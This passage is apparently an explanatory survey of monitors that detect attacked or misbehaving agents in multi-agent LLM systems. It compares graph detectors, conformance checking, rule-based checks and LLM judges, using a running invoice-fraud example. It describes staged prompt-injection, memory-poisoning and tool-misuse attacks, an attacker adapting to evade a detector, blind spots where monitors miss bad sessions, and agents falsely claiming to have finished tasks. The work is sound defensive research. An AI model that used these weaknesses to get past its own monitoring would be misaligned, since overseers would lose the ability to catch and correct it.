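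To create test cases, Advani had the language model GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good plans. In one plan for a mobile-phone customer, which began with checking roaming charges, GPT-5 added a step to search for new applications to download. Three standard detectors using averaged embeddings had F1 scores of 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69. Two of them did worse than a detector that flagged every plan, which would have scored about 0.63 because about 46 per cent of the plans in that test were bad.

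Advani's own detector reads the steps in order. One network compresses the sequence into 128 numbers and tries to rebuild the steps from them. Another converts the description of the task into 128 numbers of its own. Training minimises a sum of two penalties:

total loss = matching loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss

The matching loss is lower when a task's numbers are closer to those of its own plan than to those of other tasks' plans. The reconstruction loss is lower when the network rebuilds normal sequences more accurately. On the GPT-5 test cases, this detector had an F1 score of 0.92.

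In a separate comparison on validation data, the F1 score was 0.75 with reconstruction alone, 0.82 with matching alone and 0.92 with both, so both halves contribute. Knowing the task helped more than knowing the usual sequence of steps, which gives some support for judging a session against its own task instead of against past traffic.

On real failures, the detector caught 86 per cent of 3,802 bad traces from a security benchmark and 92 per cent of 184 logs of failed runs by groups of agents. These results are weaker evidence than they look because neither collection contained normal traces, so neither gives a false-positive rate. A detector that flagged everything would have caught 100 per cent. The detector had also never trained on traces from either source, so it may have flagged some of them only because they were unfamiliar.

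Longer plans also remain harder, with the F1 score falling from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for plans of 11 or more. Advani attributes this drop to the fixed-size summary, which uses 128 numbers however long the plan is.

### Agents as a network

Autoencoders that process a session as one long sequence make little use of who sent each message to whom. A communication graph keeps that information by treating agents as nodes and the messages between them as edges. In the invoice company's graph, the orchestrator has edges to and from both the retrieval agent and the payments agent, but those two agents have no edge between them.

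A graph neural network gives each agent a list of numbers, often an embedding of its latest message, and then repeatedly mixes each agent's numbers with those of its neighbours. After two rounds of mixing, an agent's numbers carry some information about agents two messages away. The detector can use these numbers to score each agent separately or the system as a whole.

G-Safeguard (2025) applied this idea with supervised training. It was trained on conversations in which the attacked agents were labelled, and when it identified an attacked agent, it cut that agent's links to the others. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested G-Safeguard on unfamiliar attacks. Its AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00 on the type of attack it had been trained on, but fell to between 0.60 and 0.64 when it was trained on false instructions and tested on poisoned memories. The paper's own detector, also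 called BlindGuard, trains without real attacks and scored 0.73 to 0.79 in the same test.

### Training on normal conversations and artificial noise

BlindGuard needs only normal conversations, but it gives the network something to contrast them with by corrupting some of the data. For each agent it combines three embeddings: the agent's own response, the average response of its neighbours and the average response of all the agents. During training it picks some agents at random and adds noise to their embeddings:

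corrupted embedding = original embedding + α × (length of the original) × (random direction)

Here α sets the strength of the noise. The network learns to place normal agents close together and corrupted ones far away. In a new conversation, an agent's anomaly score is the negative of its average similarity to all the agents, so the agent least like the rest scores highest.

Detection gets worse if the strength of the noise, α, is too low or too high. In one set of tests with false instructions, AUROC was 0.75 at an α of 0.8, but 0.52 at 0.03 and 0.63 at 10. Miao and colleagues used 0.8 throughout and found that values from 0.3 to 0.8 worked about equally well. A company with no attacks to test on would have to assume that the same range suits its own agents.

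The team staged all the attacks. They gave some agents false instructions, poisoned their memories or induced them to misuse tools, and arranged the agents in a chain, a tree, a star or a random network. With false instructions about common-sense questions, the attack success rate in a chain after three rounds of messages was 42 per cent without a defence, 24 per cent with BlindGuard and 19 per cent with G-Safeguard. The team also tested an attacker who knew how the detector worked and told its agents to imitate the reasoning behind the correct answer. This barely helped, and AUROC stayed between 0.76 and 0.84.

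However, much of BlindGuard's performance comes from comparing agents with one another, which needs no history. Miao and colleagues tested this by comparing the agents' raw embeddings without the trained model. Against poisoned memories, training raised AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.05. Against false instructions, training raised it by as much as 0.20 but slightly lowered it in the random communication network.

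Comparing agents with one another makes sense when they are all answering the same question, as they were in these tests. The invoice company's agents have different jobs. Its payments agent talks about transfers and its retrieval agent about purchase orders, so one agent will always differ from the rest, even when all of them are behaving normally. BlindGuard's training on normal conversations might compensate for this, but these experiments don't test that.

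The procedure for raising alarms was also unrealistic. Exactly three agents were under attack in every test, and the detector always isolated the three with the highest scores. It would isolate three agents even if none were under attack. The team also tried a fixed threshold, which doesn't require knowing the number of attackers. Protection was similar in most cases, but against poisoned memories in the star and random networks, the attack success rate rose from about 9 per cent to 15 or 16 per cent. The team reported attack success for this variant but not false alarms.

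### Finer evidence from individual words

A few malicious words may barely change the embedding of a whole response, the same dilution that can affect an average over steps. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with XG-Guard, which embeds each response both as a whole and token by token.

XG-Guard averages the agents' representations into a theme for the conversation, then scores each response and each token by its distance from that theme. It trains only on normal conversations, learning to match agents with the theme of their own conversation and to separate them from the themes of other conversations, which stand in for attacks.

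Combining the two scores turned out to be difficult. The token scores are so sensitive that a few malicious words can pull the theme towards the attack, and then the innocent agents look abnormal. Pan and colleagues deal with this by weighting the token score:

final score = response score + (covariance of the two scores) × token score

If the two scores rank the agents in opposite orders, the covariance is negative and reverses the token score. For tool attacks in a tree network, AUROC was above 0.99 with the covariance weighting, 0.91 without token scores, and 0.48 with a simple average of the two scores, which is no better than chance.

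Pan and colleagues ran all three graph detectors on the same staged attacks, again with three agents flagged each time. The ranges below show AUROC across the four network layouts.

| Attack | G-Safeguard (supervised) | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False instructions, common-sense questions | 0.98–1.00 | 0.75–0.84 | 0.87–0.91 |
| False instructions, exam questions | 0.98–1.00 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.92–0.95 |
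| False instructions, maths problems | 0.98–0.99 | 0.56–0.74 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Misuse of tools | 0.98–1.00 | 0.80–0.94 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Poisoned memory, retrieved documents | 0.98–1.00 | 0.76–0.87 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Poisoned memory, common-sense questions | 0.95–0.96 | 0.71–0.78 | 0.91–0.96 |

Finer evidence clearly helps on these attacks, and XG-Guard comes close to the supervised detector without training on labelled attacks. The scores are far above the 0.70 that Ma and colleagues found for the best one-class detector of agents' honest mistakes. Staged attacks may be easier to spot than honest mistakes, because an agent ordered to defend a wrong answer or collect personal data writes things that the other agents have no reason to write.

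The token scores also help a reviewer see which parts of a message to check. In the paper's examples, XG-Guard highlighted phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details". It sometimes highlighted punctuation too, because a comma's embedding also reflects the meaning of the words around it. The paper gives only a handful of such examples and no measurement of how often XG-Guard highlighted the right words.

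### Scoring a message before delivery

BlindGuard and XG-Guard score agents on what they have already written, and the payments agent may have moved the money by then. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how a message would affect the whole group before deciding whether to deliver it.

A pilot experiment with six agents motivated their work. The team attacked one agent through its tools and compared each agent's internal representation with that from a clean run. No agent's representation changed by more than 3 per cent, but the system's combined representation changed by 52 per cent. The team concludes that small local changes can add up to a large one.

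The contrast may be partly due to how the team combined the agents' representations. If the system's representation were a simple average of theirs, a gap that wide could arise only if the agents' normal representations largely cancelled out, leaving a small total to divide by. The pilot is a reason to score the system as well as its agents, but it doesn't establish how much harm spreads.

SAIGuard handles each incoming message as follows:

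1. It represents every agent by its role, memory, tools and past exchanges.
2. It adds the message to the recipient's representation only.
3. It runs a graph neural network in which each layer approximates one round of communication. This estimates how the message would spread without running the agents' language models.
4. An autoencoder trained on normal traces tries to rebuild the predicted state of each agent and of the whole system.
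5. If the error for any agent, or for the system, exceeds its threshold, SAIGuard intervenes. It blocks a suspicious message from outside. If somebody has tampered with a message between two agents, it discards the message and asks the sender to write it again.

Rewriting a message keeps both agents at work, whereas cutting off the orchestrator would stop every invoice.

The thresholds come entirely from normal traces. This avoids a difficulty with the monitor that Solomon and colleagues built, which needed known failures to set its threshold. The formula is:

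threshold = median error + k × 1.4826 × MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of an error from the median. The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable with a standard deviation when errors follow a normal distribution, and k controls the detector's sensitivity.

Using medians keeps a few bad traces in the trusted data from raising the threshold too much. Suppose seven trusted sessions have errors of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 6.0, and the last was an attack that nobody noticed. The median is 1.1 and the MAD is 0.2, so with k set to 3 the threshold is about 2.0. A threshold of three standard deviations above the mean would be about 7, so the same attack could pass again.

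Checking every agent for every message creates many chances for a false alarm. If errors followed a normal distribution and k were 3, a harmless message would exceed the threshold in about one of every 740 comparisons. The invoice company has three agents, so each message needs four comparisons. A four-message invoice needs 16, so up to 2 per cent of harmless invoices would raise an alarm. The real figure could be higher, because squared errors usually have a long upper tail.

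Shi and colleagues report that SAIGuard lowered attack success rates across several network layouts while the agents still worked together effectively. The researchers staged these attacks too, with false instructions in maths problems and attempts to make agents misuse their tools.

### What these detectors cost

Neural detectors' alarms are harder to check than counts, which a reviewer can compare with the log. An autoencoder's alarm is a single error value. With execution features, the monitor can at least list the measurements that the network reconstructed least accurately, such as token use or tool failures. If the input is text, the least accurate item might be the 211th number in an embedding, which means nothing to a person. Solomon and colleagues added agents that explain each alarm in words, and an automated check gave those explanations an average of 7.5 out of 10, but this again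 requires running a language model for every alarm.

The detectors also need a lot of normal data from the right application. Advani, for example, trained on 5,752 good plans. Training can be quick, and the monitor by Solomon and colleagues took little more than an hour on an ordinary processor. Collecting representative runs is harder, and a single change to the agents can make those runs out of date. When the team gave the trip planner's agents a new tool for checking the weather, the false-positive rate rose from 25 to 89 per cent. Rewording one agent's description raised it only to 27 per cent.

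Access to text may be the biggest obstacle. The invoice company would have to start recording message text, including bank details. The text autoencoder by Solomon and colleagues uses the model outputs behind the messages. If an outside vendor runs the payments agent, the company can't embed that agent's model outputs, only the messages it exchanges with the agent. The company could delete the text after computing embeddings, but then staff would have no messages to read when an alarm came.

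Even full access to the text may not expose the fraudster. Sentence embeddings mainly capture what a message is about, so two answers that differ only in the account number will probably have almost the same embedding. The missing staff confirmation is more useful evidence. A company that already wants that confirmation before every change of account can write it as a rule instead of training a network to infer it from past sessions.

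## Declaring in advance which exchanges are allowed

The people who design a workflow usually know which exchanges it permits. For instance, the designers who decided that the invoice company's staff must confirm new bank accounts can write that down as a rule, even though past traffic can't show whether the decision was right.

The best argument for declaring allowed exchanges in advance is that a baseline learned from history can turn a bad habit into a norm. Suppose staff let half the new accounts through without checking them during a few busy months. In a baseline built from those months, skipping the check would have a surprisal of only 1 bit, while a written rule requiring the check would flag every case. Rules don't depend on frequency, so they also don't flag a legitimate step that happens once a year, and they apply from an agent's first day.

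### Protocols for software agents

Older agent languages such as FIPA-ACL gave every message a type, so designers could also specify the order in which the types were allowed to occur. The main standards body was the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA). *FIPA Interaction Protocols* lists 22 message types, including "request", "agree" and "call for proposal".

Under the standard that FIPA (2002) published for requests, a conversation goes like this:

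1. One agent sends a request.
2. The other agent refuses, which ends the matter, or agrees. It may leave out the "agree" message if it can do the job quickly.
3. After agreeing, it must report that it failed, that it has finished, or that it has finished with a certain result.

Every message carries a conversation identifier, which the requesting agent assigns. At any point the receiver of a message may reply that it did not understand, and the requesting agent may cancel.

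A monitor can check exchanges against a short table of which message types may follow which. A refusal followed by a result is a violation, even if it has happened often before. The check doesn't need trusted traces or a threshold.

However, the protocol covers only one request at a time. The fraudulent invoice session consists of two questions to the retrieval agent and a request to the payments agent, and FIPA's standard allows each of these conversations. It doesn't require staff to confirm anything between them. FIPA acknowledged that real uses would almost certainly need more detail, and it left out conversations nested inside others.

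### Following a team through a few messages

A declared plan can also help a monitor interpret the messages it sees. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Overseer, a system built to follow a simulated evacuation by 11 to 20 agents, including helicopter pilots and a route planner. Overseer had the team's plan, which contained about 40 joint activities, and a chart of which subteam did what. Its only other evidence was the agents' routine messages to one another.

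A team of 11 exchanged only about 100 messages in a run. Announcing the start and end of every activity would have taken about 2,000, and regular status reports about 50,000 in 15 minutes.

Overseer used the plan to fill in for missing reports. If one transport helicopter announced that it had started its part of the landing, Overseer inferred that the other transports had too, and that the escorts had begun their assigned part. If a message normally accompanied a certain step and none had arrived, Overseer inferred that the team had probably not reached that step.

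Across ten runs, Overseer identified what the agents were doing with an average accuracy of 84 per cent. Tracking each agent separately, without using the relationships between them, was less than 4 per cent accurate. Human novices given the same plan and messages reached about 60 per cent.

Overseer assumed that the agents were truthful, which is reasonable for a cooperating team but not for one that an attacker may have infiltrated. A compromised retrieval agent could falsely report that staff had confirmed the account. Because Overseer had learned from successful runs, its predictions about when agents would send messages were also less useful in two runs where more agents crashed or stopped responding, which is when an operator would most want a reliable monitor.

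### Aligning a session with the workflow

Companies checked their business processes against written models long before they used AI agents. This is called conformance checking, and it is part of process mining, the study of business processes through their logs. The leading technique is alignment, which searches for the permitted sequence of steps closest to the recorded one, called the trace. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) distinguishes three cases at each point in an alignment. A step can appear in both the trace and the model, only in the model, or only in the trace. Missing and extra steps each carry a penalty.

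Suppose the company's workflow for an invoice with new bank details has seven steps. The fraudulent session aligns with it as follows, with each missing or extra step counted as 1.

| Recorded in the trace | Declared in the workflow | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Request for purchase order and bank details | Same | 0 |
| Answer, mentioning a change of bank | Same | 0 |
| Request for the new account number | Same | 0 |
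| Answer with an account number | Same | 0 |
| Nothing | Staff confirm the account | 1 |
| Payment request | Same | 0 |
| Confirmation of payment | Same | 0 |

The total cost is 1, and the alignment shows exactly what was missing and where. To compare sessions of different lengths, Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025), in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, give a measure called fitness:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment ÷ worst-case cost)

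In the worst case nothing matches, so all six recorded steps are extra and all seven declared steps are missing, which makes 13 deviations. The fraudulent session has one deviation, so its fitness is 1 − 1/13 = 0.92.

An honest session might include the staff confirmation but also a clarification question and reply that the designers forgot to allow for. These two extra steps lower its fitness to 1 − 2/16 = 0.88, so it looks worse than the fraudulent session.

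The remedy is to weight steps differently. If a missing staff confirmation has a weight of 10 and everything else still has a weight of 1, the fraudulent session's fitness falls to 1 − 10/22 = 0.55, while the honest session's is 1 − 2/25 = 0.92.

Higher penalties can hide a missing confirmation if the workflow offers a choice of paths. The company's full workflow would also include the ordinary four-message invoice, which needs no confirmation. The software looks for the match with the lowest penalty, so it would treat the fraudulent session as an ordinary invoice with two extra messages, for a penalty of 2 instead of 10. It would report the extra messages about an account number but no missing confirmation. To prevent this, the designers have to make the choice of path depend on the data, so that any payment to an account not already on file must follow the longer path.

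Finding the best alignment can also take a long time. Schwanen and van der Aalst prove that the problem is NP-complete even for some simple kinds of workflow with parallel steps, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is much easier when steps happen one at a time, and it is not difficult for an invoice with seven steps.

Incomplete logs may be a bigger problem. *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026) applies conformance checking to standard distributed traces, which many organisations already collect. But if the invoice company's staff confirm accounts by telephone, the traces won't contain the confirmation, and every genuine change of bank will raise an alarm until the staff start logging their calls.

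### Rules instead of a complete workflow

Under a complete workflow, every unlisted step counts as a deviation. The alternative is to write separate rules and allow everything they don't forbid. One such rule is "No payment to a new account until staff have confirmed that account", which applies however many clarification questions come first.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, created a language for rules of this kind. It builds on temporal logic, a notation for what must always, eventually or never happen. Each rule has a weight, and a trace's compliance score is:

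compliance = 1 − (weight of the broken rules ÷ weight of all the rules)

Software can check some rules before an agent acts. For example, it can block a payment that lacks a confirmation. It can check other rules only when the session ends. If every payment must eventually produce a receipt, a missing receipt doesn't break the rule until then, because it could still arrive.

### Deriving the rules from traces

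Writing rules by hand takes time and leaves gaps. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, combined the two approaches by extracting an explicit structure and readable rules from past traces. Their system, TraceAegis, builds its baseline in four steps:

1. It collects the tool calls from normal runs, with their inputs, outputs and order. It doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning.
2. It assigns each tool to a level. A tool's level starts as its earliest position in any trace, and the system adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all traces. Tools on the same level can run in either order.
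3. It splits each trace into short units that descend through the levels. If a clinic's agent looks up symptoms, gets recommendations and then consults both orthopaedics and psychiatry, the trace becomes two units, one for each department.
4. A language model writes a rule for each unit and merges similar ones. Two traces might produce the rule that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

TraceAegis then checks the order and content of a new trace. It raises an alarm if the trace contains a unit that has never occurred before. Otherwise, a language model compares the details with the rules. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the order check but should fail the content check.

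Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on two simulated agents, one that directed patients to clinic departments and one that handled purchasing requests for a car manufacturer. The dataset for each agent had 1,300 normal traces and 300 bad ones. Half the bad traces followed a new and malicious sequence, such as searching for sensitive files, and the other half followed a familiar sequence with the wrong content. The table compares the F1 scores of five language models when they judged the traces on their own and as part of TraceAegis.

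| Language model | Clinic, alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Purchasing, alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

TraceAegis improved every model's score, but the number of false alarms still depended heavily on the model. The accuracy figures imply that the test sets contained equal numbers of normal and bad traces. On that basis, the false-positive rate for the clinic was about 3 per cent with DeepSeek-V3 and 36 per cent with Gemma.

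In the purchasing test, TraceAegis caught all 150 malicious sequences with every model, but only 64 to 130 of the 150 traces with wrong content, depending on the model. The order of steps is easy to check when the workflow hardly varies, but checking content still requires a language model's judgement.

The levels mattered more than the content rules. DeepSeek-V3's F1 score on the clinic data fell from 0.965 to 0.756 without the levels, because the rules mixed up visits to different departments. It fell only to 0.908 without the content rules.

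Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company used to find software vulnerabilities. The company's security testers planted instructions that, for example, made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such disruptions. The team gives no false-positive rate for this test.

These results provide little evidence about groups of agents, because all the traces came from single agents calling tools, mostly in fixed workflows. The only comparison methods were language models judging traces unaided.

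Deriving rules from history also brings back the problem of bad habits. If half the past changes of account went unconfirmed, the sequence without a confirmation will count as familiar. TraceAegis lets new traces add relationships between tools but never remove them, so later good behaviour won't correct the mistake. But staff can read the rules and notice that one is missing a condition, which would be very hard with an autoencoder.

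### Free text and improvised plans

Rules are harder to apply to free text. The retrieval agent might write that "the new account has been confirmed", and the monitor would have to decide whether that counts as a confirmation by staff.

Elkoussy and Perez avoid this difficulty by writing rules about tool calls and the data that passes through them. One rule requires every name, file path and number in an agent's answer to have appeared in a tool's output, which should catch invented facts. It would not catch the invoice fraud, because the account number did appear in a tool's output, as part of the fraudster's letter. The company would need a narrower rule that accepts account numbers only from its verified supplier records.

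Agents that plan their own work are harder to accommodate. Elkoussy and Perez gave seven language models procedures to follow with simple arithmetic tools, and the order of the calls was the weakest part of every model's compliance. Three of the models show how little this could have to do with getting the right answer:

| Model | Order checks passed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62% | 99% |
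| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15% | 94% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 69% | 43% |

A monitor that required the declared order would have flagged many of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's successful runs. If the order was only the designers' preferred way of working, these would be false alarms that waste a reviewer's time. But if the order put a safety check before an irreversible action, a run that skipped the check should be flagged even if its result was correct.

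A specification fixed before the run also can't adapt to what the agents discover. Elkoussy and Perez give the example of an agent that sensibly skips part of a procedure because an earlier search found nothing. They leave rules that change during a run to future work, and their current rules don't cover coordination between agents.

Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules. Rehse and colleagues cite the lack of available process models as one reason few organisations use conformance checking. When the invoice company adds its tax-code agent, checking against a complete workflow will flag every session that involves the new agent until the designers approve the change and update the document.

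### Specifying only the consequential steps

Defenders of declared rules can concede most of this and still keep the rules that matter. Clarification questions and the order of searches can vary freely, since mistakes there are usually easy to correct. Payments are not. The invoice company might need only three rules:

- Only the orchestrator may request a payment.
- Each invoice may lead to only one payment.
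- A payment may go to an account that is not on file only after a member of staff has confirmed that account.

Changing the agents' plans or adding a tax-code agent doesn't affect these rules. They concern the payment itself, so the monitor does not have to interpret conversations. The confirmation should come from a system that staff log in to, not from an agent's message.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate version in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. They worry that agents lose track of rules when summarising and delegating work. In their example, an instruction not to delete anything outside one folder turns into "clean up irrelevant files". They would store each important rule outside the conversation, with a version number, a scope and an expiry date, and have software check the current version before any critical action. They aim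 to protect the critical rules without "freezing" the agents' other behaviour. The guarantee holds only if every critical action is checked and the software correctly works out the action's effects.

It isn't always obvious which steps are consequential. Li and colleagues describe a coding agent that leaks a password-like key in an internal message while its final answer looks harmless. A company that checked only payments and file deletions would miss this leak. Adding rules about message content brings back the difficulty with free text.

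How the software responds to a violation also matters. Elkoussy and Perez blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let the agent repeat it, which raised average compliance for five of the seven models. A stricter version, which ended the run after repeated violations, lowered compliance for three of them because they had no chance to recover. Ending a session halfway through a real transaction can also do damage. If the payments agent has already sent the money, the invoice might stay marked as unpaid, and somebody might pay it again.

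Some harmful sessions break no rules. Elkoussy and Perez warn that following a harmful procedure perfectly does not make it safe, and that a sound procedure can fail if its inputs are false. The fraudster might telephone the company, pose as the supplier and persuade a member of staff to confirm the new account. The session would then contain every required step in the right order, with a fitness of 1. The company could require staff to call the number already on file instead of accepting incoming calls, but it would have to anticipate the fraud to write that rule.

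## Judging each session against the task it serves

Suppose the invoice company's orchestrator asks the retrieval agent for the bank details of all 400 suppliers. The request is appropriate if the finance director has ordered a year-end check of supplier records. But if the orchestrator is supposed to be paying one invoice, the same request, word for word, may mean that somebody is stealing the list.

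A baseline learned from past traffic would probably flag the year-end check, because it happens only once a year. A declared workflow would have to permit the request so that the check could run, and unless the designers tied that permission to one kind of task, it would permit the theft too. The best argument for contextual judgement is that a monitor can't tell the two sessions apart without checking what the agents were asked to do, whether the person who asked had the authority, and whether the messages help to do it.

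In one trial, Snowflake, a cloud data software company, tested its own monitor, Dangerous Agent Activity Detection (DAAD), on about 6,000 sessions by staff whose job was to attack the company's systems and find weaknesses. DAAD at first detected potentially risky activity by every tester. Once it accounted for what they were authorised to test, it issued no alerts. But a monitor that ignored everything the testers did would also have issued no alerts, and Snowflake doesn't report a case where a tester went beyond the authorised scope.

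### What the judge reads and returns

Nobody has a formula for whether a message serves a task, so monitors use a language model, usually called an LLM judge, to decide. In a typical prompt from *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of judging agents, the model receives the agent's instruction and the trace, and must look for errors, explain its reasoning and then return a verdict of true or false.

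That prompt asks whether the agent completed its instruction, which isn't quite what a monitor needs to know. The agents in the fraudulent invoice session did complete theirs, since they paid the invoice. To catch the fraud, the company would have to show the judge more:

- the request that opened the session, and who made it
- what that person and each agent are allowed to do
- the company's policy on payments and new bank accounts
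- every message, tool call and result in order, with a note of where each piece of information came from.

With all of that, the judge could notice that the account number came from a letter attached to the invoice and that staff never confirmed it.

Designers also vary the question a judge answers. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares six judges for agents that operate phones. One splits the task into necessary sub-goals and checks whether the agent achieved each one. Another asks separately about success, side effects, wasted actions and loops. The benchmark uses only the answer about success, but the answer about side effects would matter more to the invoice company.

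A judge that sees only the final reply can miss faults in the steps that led to it. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk and planted single faults in correct runs, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. Many of these faults left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged those runs exactly as often as the correct ones. The same model caught all of these faults when it saw every step and was instructed to check each one. It did worse when it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, so the instructions matter as well as the evidence.

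### From a verdict to a score

Judges often return a confidence score along with a true or false verdict, so that the operator has a threshold to adjust. Snowflake's system returns a decision, the supporting evidence, a short rationale and a confidence score. Google Cloud stores the likelihood that each session contains a true anomaly, as a number from 0 to 1.

If the judge instead gives its confidence in its own verdict, the monitor has to convert that confidence into a score. "Bad" with 90 per cent confidence becomes 0.9, and "normal" with 90 per cent confidence becomes 0.1.

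Another method is to run the judge several times and score the session by the share of runs that flag it. With three runs, the only possible scores are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

A stated confidence can be treated as a probability only after somebody has checked that it matches the results, so that about nine in ten of the sessions that score 0.9 turn out to be bad. Mohammadi notes that earlier research found that language models tend to overstate their confidence. The scores may still put sessions in a useful order for review, but to choose a threshold, the company would need a set of sessions that staff have already checked.

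### SentinelAgent's execution graph

A long trace is hard to judge as a whole, so He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, turn each run into a graph that can be checked in parts. Before the agents start, their monitor, also called SentinelAgent, uses the system's configuration to draw a communication graph of the permitted contacts, with agents and tools as nodes. During the run, it adds each message, with its time and content, and the details of each tool call. SentinelAgent checks the result, called a dynamic execution graph, at three levels.

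| Level | What SentinelAgent checks | How |
|---|---|---|
| Node | Whether an agent or tool behaves as its declared role requires | Permission rules, and a safety model from IBM that looks for attempts to override an agent's rules and for invented tool calls |
| Edge | Whether a message carries a hidden instruction or pulls the work away from its purpose | LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail that checks whether the conversation stays aligned |
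| Path | Whether a chain of steps matches a known route for an attack | A library of attack paths |

When a path matches, SentinelAgent repeats the node and edge checks with a stricter threshold. If it still finds nothing wrong, it refers the case to security staff.

A language model drafts the library from the agents' roles, tools and permissions, and security experts then correct it. He and colleagues decided against treating every path outside the predicted normal ones as a possible attack, because they expected too many false alarms.

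One of their examples shows why a monitor can't judge a session by its path alone. A stranger emails an automated assistant to ask what its user is doing right now. One agent classifies the email as a minor enquiry that needs a calendar check. A second agent looks at the calendar and tells the stranger about a dinner with the user's wife. A legitimate question about the user's availability would take the same path, so the monitor also has to check what the reply reveals and to whom.

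The evaluation consists of two case studies, the email assistant and Magentic-One, a general-purpose group of agents from Microsoft. He and colleagues staged the attacks and report that SentinelAgent detected them. They give no detection rate, no false-positive rate and no comparison with another monitor. The library already contained the attack routes, so the case studies reveal little about how SentinelAgent handles attacks that nobody has anticipated. They show that the design can work on a few examples, which is much weaker evidence than there is for the graph detectors described earlier.

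### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

In April 2026, Google announced Agent Anomaly Detection, a commercial monitor of this general kind that combines statistical models with an LLM judge (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*). It was still in private preview in September 2026, and customers have to request access, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*.

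Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

1. Statistical and small machine-learning models scan the traffic for outliers, which cuts down the number of sessions that need closer attention.
2. A reasoning model examines the flagged sessions, decides whether each is a threat and explains its decision in ordinary language.
3. For cases that need it, a further analysis goes through individual tool calls and their inputs.

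In an example from Help Net Security, a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, starting further down the catalogue each time, until it has retrieved everything. No call fails or breaks an explicit policy. The first layer flags the session because of the number of calls and their repetition. The second layer classifies the whole exchange as systematic copying of the catalogue. It reports "resource exhaustion" with critical severity and a probability of 95 per cent, and suggests limiting or blocking the user's access to the tool.

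An employee doing the annual stocktake might need the same calls. The example doesn't include the user's job or permissions, which would distinguish a stocktake from a theft. One suggested remedy is to add an authorisation check for bulk access, so the agent apparently had none. Google is also working on a way for customers to define anomalies in their own words, combine these definitions with fixed rules and test them on past traffic. That would let a company supply some of the missing context.

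The product works only with agents built and run on Google's tools, and customers must record the text of prompts and responses. Google Cloud's documentation gives no detection or false-positive rates.

### What the first stage misses

In a design like Google's, the judge never sees a session that the first stage lets through. Suppose the first stage catches 70 per cent of bad sessions, and the judge confirms 90 per cent of the ones it receives:

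share found = 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63

Out of 1,000 bad sessions, the first stage misses 300 and the judge wrongly clears another 70, so the system catches 630. A perfect judge would raise the total only to 700. If the company instead loosened the first stage until it caught 85 per cent of bad sessions, the same judge would catch about 765, but it would also have to check many more normal sessions.

The 90 per cent figure has to come from sessions that the first stage flagged. If the company measured its judge on other bad sessions, multiplying the two rates could give the wrong answer.

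The order of the stages also reintroduces the weakness of relying on past traffic. The judge may have full information about tasks and authority, but it reviews only sessions that already look statistically unusual. It would probably receive the request for 400 suppliers' bank details. It could also have detected the missing confirmation in the fraudulent invoice session, but that session might not reach it, because it involved only one payment for a normal amount and two extra messages.

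The company could avoid this problem by choosing some sessions based on how much harm they could cause, rather than on their statistics. For instance, it could send the judge every session that includes a payment to a new account, even if the session looks ordinary.

The company could also check a random sample of the sessions that the first stage passed. If 20,000 sessions pass in a month and staff find one bad session among the 500 they check, the first stage may be missing about 40 a month. An estimate based on a single case is very rough, but without a sample the company would have none. Snowflake, whose monitor also has a cheap first stage and a more capable second one, had every trace in its trials reviewed, including those that DAAD had cleared. Three reasoning models reviewed each trace independently, and people settled the disagreements. Snowflake doesn't report how many missed cases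 this uncovered.

The other option is to run both detectors on every session and raise an alarm if either flags it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that wrongly claim to have finished a task, and found that a small statistical detector and an LLM judge were partly complementary. If the two detectors in the invented case missed bad sessions independently, and the judge caught 90 per cent of them, together they would miss 0.30 × 0.10 = 3 per cent of them. In practice, both detectors are likely to miss a subtle session, so the real figure would be higher. Their false alarms would also add up, and the judge would have to read every session.

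### Cost and delay

Judging every session takes many tokens because the judge needs the whole trace. *MCAIR* (2026) reports that judging the full trace instead of the final answer raised the average from about 1,160 tokens per run to about 5,000 with one model and 5,500 with another. Each call took about one to three seconds. At 5,000 tokens a session, a company with 10,000 sessions a day would use 50 million tokens a day on judging. If a first stage sent only 2 per cent of sessions to the judge, that would fall to 1 million.

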